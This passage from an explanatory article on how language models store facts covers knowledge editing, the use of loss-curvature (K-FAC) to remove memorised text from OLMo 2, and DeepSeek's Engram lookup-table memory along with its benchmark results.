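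Both interpretations can hold in the same model, and the balance may vary between designs. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models, LLaDA and Dream, that fill in blanks throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. Three methods of locating facts agreed in both models. In LLaDA, the located layers closely matched the best layers for editing (a correlation of 0.98). In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, and edits also worked well in many layers outside the located region. Because the three methods agreed, a simple measurement error is less likely, so overriding is the better explanation for Dream.

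### Why directions used by few examples look flat

Deleting something already in the model avoids part of this problem, because it adds nothing that could override the old fact. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did this without looking for any particular fact. They removed the parts of the weights that have little effect on the loss averaged over a large sample of text, then measured which abilities got worse.

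Curvature describes how sharply the loss rises when the weights move away from a low point. If one example has curvature h in some direction, moving the weights a distance x in that direction raises its loss by about ½hx². Earlier research had found high curvature for memorised examples, since a small change to the right weights is enough to break an exact recitation. But suppose only a fraction p of all examples use that direction. The average curvature is then

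average curvature = p · h

A direction with a curvature of 1,000 for one example in a million has an average of 0.001. A direction with a curvature of only 1 for half of all examples has an average of 0.5, which is 500 times larger. In the average, the directions behind individual memories therefore look flat and those behind widely shared skills look curved. (These numbers are invented.)

A full table of curvatures would need an entry for every pair of weights, far too many to compute. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC, which works on one grid at a time. They ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo 2 with seven billion weights and computed two averages for each MLP grid:

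A = average of a aᵀ

G = average of g gᵀ

where a is the input to the grid and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. They then found the eigenvectors of both, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how strongly the data uses them. Let v_j be the eigenvectors of A, with eigenvalues μ_j, and u_i those of G, with eigenvalues λ_i. The grid splits exactly into

W = Σ c_ij · u_i v_jᵀ, where c_ij = u_iᵀ W v_j

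and the approximate curvature of each part is λ_i · μ_j. A part therefore counts as flat if inputs rarely point along v_j, if the loss hardly depends on u_i, or both. Merullo and colleagues kept the most curved parts until these made up 60% of the total and set the rest to zero. They did this to two of the three MLP grids in each of layers 23, 24 and 25. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explanation from the company where they work, compares the method to principal component analysis, except that it ranks directions by their influence on the loss instead of by how much the data varies along them.

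The curvature method's A is the same kind of average as the C in ROME's rank-one edit, although the two methods apply to different grids of weights. ROME divides by C so that a new fact goes mainly into rarely used directions. The curvature method removes such directions, which tests whether training had already stored anything useful there.

### What the model loses with the flat directions

Before the edit, the model recited almost all of a set of memorised passages, producing 48 tokens exactly when given the preceding 64. Afterwards it recited 3.4% of them. On a separate set of historical quotations, not used to choose the settings, recitation fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. A competing method that learns to suppress chosen passages did nearly as well on passages from the same source as its training examples (6.0%), but the model still recited 60% of the quotations. The flat directions thus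 seem to support memorised text in general.

Other abilities suffered to different degrees.

| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic and mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8. But the model mainly lost the ability to supply facts itself. It could still answer factual questions when it had a text to read, so general damage doesn't easily explain the pattern in the table.

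Arithmetic is harder to interpret. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model reasoned exactly as before and wrote the correct sum, 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the result as 220 instead of 260. The model may have memorised many small sums, or it may calculate by a precise method that uses directions the model rarely uses for other text. Merullo and colleagues say that their results can't distinguish these explanations, so a flat direction does not necessarily store memorised material.

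Accuracy fell most on rare kinds of facts. It changed by only a few points on common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on the chief executives of companies. This result is the closest the experiment comes to the lighthouse example, and it fits the idea that rare facts depend on seldom-used directions. The ordering by frequency is only approximate because it comes from measurements on an earlier OLMo model with different training data. The experiment also compares kinds of facts, not individual facts, so it doesn't show that accuracy fell more for rarely mentioned companies than for famous ones.

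A similar test on an image classifier suggests that memories can mask more general knowledge without erasing it. The researchers gave 10% of the training images random labels, which the network could learn only by memorising them. Removing flat directions reduced how often the network gave these images their false labels from 81.6% to 3.5%. It also raised how often the network classified them correctly from 10.5% to 66.5%, although it had never been trained on their true labels.

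Removing the weakest singular components of a single layer also suppressed recitation about as well as the curvature method did. Together with Zhang's editing experiments, this result suggests that a model can store new facts in its weaker directions with little harm to its general skills, and that it loses existing memories when those directions are removed. Neither experiment isolates a single fact, and the curvature edit covered only three layers. Merullo and colleagues warn that apparently deleted memories may return after further training.

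### Average curvature and the average gradient

In the calculation p · h, averaging dilutes a rare fact's curvature, just as averaging over a batch dilutes its gradient. A fact's small share of either average is therefore a poor measure of how strongly the weights affect that fact.

Averaging curvatures differs from averaging gradients, however. Gradients can point in opposite directions and cancel, but the curvatures in this method are averages of squares, which can't be negative, so averaging only dilutes them. Gradients also change the weights, while the average curvature describes a model that has finished learning. A fact the model has learned well may have almost no gradient left but still have high curvature.

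The result also provides no evidence about the effect of batch size. The researchers measured one finished model and used their sample of 20 million tokens, about six of GPT-3's batches, only to estimate the averages. A fact that appeared in just 100 of GPT-3's training documents would have had less than a 1% chance of appearing in a sample of that size.

Low average curvature suggests one reason rare facts might survive. If little other text uses a direction, gradients from other text would rarely disturb it. This is an inference from the finished model, and testing it would require following the same directions through training while inserting facts at known times.

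### Models with a place set aside for facts

Developers can also decide in advance where a model should store knowledge. In gradient routing, for example, the training program sets the gradients of most weights to zero whenever it processes a chosen kind of text, so that only the remaining weights learn from that text. Another approach is to give the model a lookup table.

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes such a table, called Engram, developed at DeepSeek. At each position, Engram merges variants such as upper and lower case, then takes the last two tokens and the last three. Eight fixed formulas (hashes) for each sequence length convert the tokens into row numbers in several large tables, and the model joins the vectors from those rows into one memory vector. Unrelated phrases sometimes share a row, but with eight different hashes they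 are unlikely to share all their rows.

The same phrase can mean different things, so a gate controls how much of the memory enters the residual stream. If h is the current vector at that position and k and v are two linear transformations of the memory vector, then

gate = σ(h · k / √d), after rescaling h and k to a standard size

output = gate × v

where d is the number of dimensions and σ squeezes the result between 0 and 1. In practice, the gate opens most at the ends of names and set phrases, such as "Alexander the Great".

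Engram nearly gives "Port Arden" its own table rows. Those rows receive gradients only from text that contains the name or one of the few phrases that share a row with it, so most other training text can't overwrite them. Cheng and colleagues trained the tables with Adam, at five times the normal learning rate and without weight decay, and used Muon elsewhere. Adam helps rare items most when each row has its own weights, as it does here.

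Cheng and colleagues compared two models with 26.7 billion weights each, trained on the same 262 billion tokens. One was an ordinary mixture of experts, and the other replaced some experts with a table of 5.7 billion weights. With the table, accuracy rose from 48.8% to 50.7% on TriviaQA and from 57.4% to 60.4% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. It rose more on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, from 50.9% to 55.9%. They attribute this to the early layers no longer having to assemble familiar names, which leaves more layers for other work. In smaller models, giving the table about a fifth to a quarter of the inactive weights worked best, and larger shares eventually made the model worse.

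When they switched off the table's output in the trained model, the model kept only 29% to 44% of its scores on factual tests but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. They conclude that the table is the main store of the model's factual knowledge. They caution that switching it off may also disrupt the model in other ways, because the model never trained without it. If later layers rely on the table to recognise a name, they may fail to retrieve facts they store themselves.

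DeepSeek has since put the design into a much larger model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes two Engram modules with 196 billion weights in total, which look up sequences of two, three and four tokens. According to *NGM* (2026), Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses similar tables. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) finds that the two models differ in how they process the vectors after the gate. NGM's own method builds its lookup vectors from a model's existing token vectors and adds no trained memory.

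A model can't always use facts kept in a separate store. GRACE, an editing method that saves new facts in an added module, left unrelated answers unchanged through Yang's 1,000 edits. But the edited models answered only about 2% of the edited questions correctly, because the module seldom activated when the wording of the prompt changed.

These designs show that training can concentrate much of a model's factual knowledge in chosen weights. They can't show where an ordinary model stores facts, because adding the table changes what the other weights learn. The comparison model without a table scored almost as well on TriviaQA, so it must have stored most of the same facts in its experts and attention layers.
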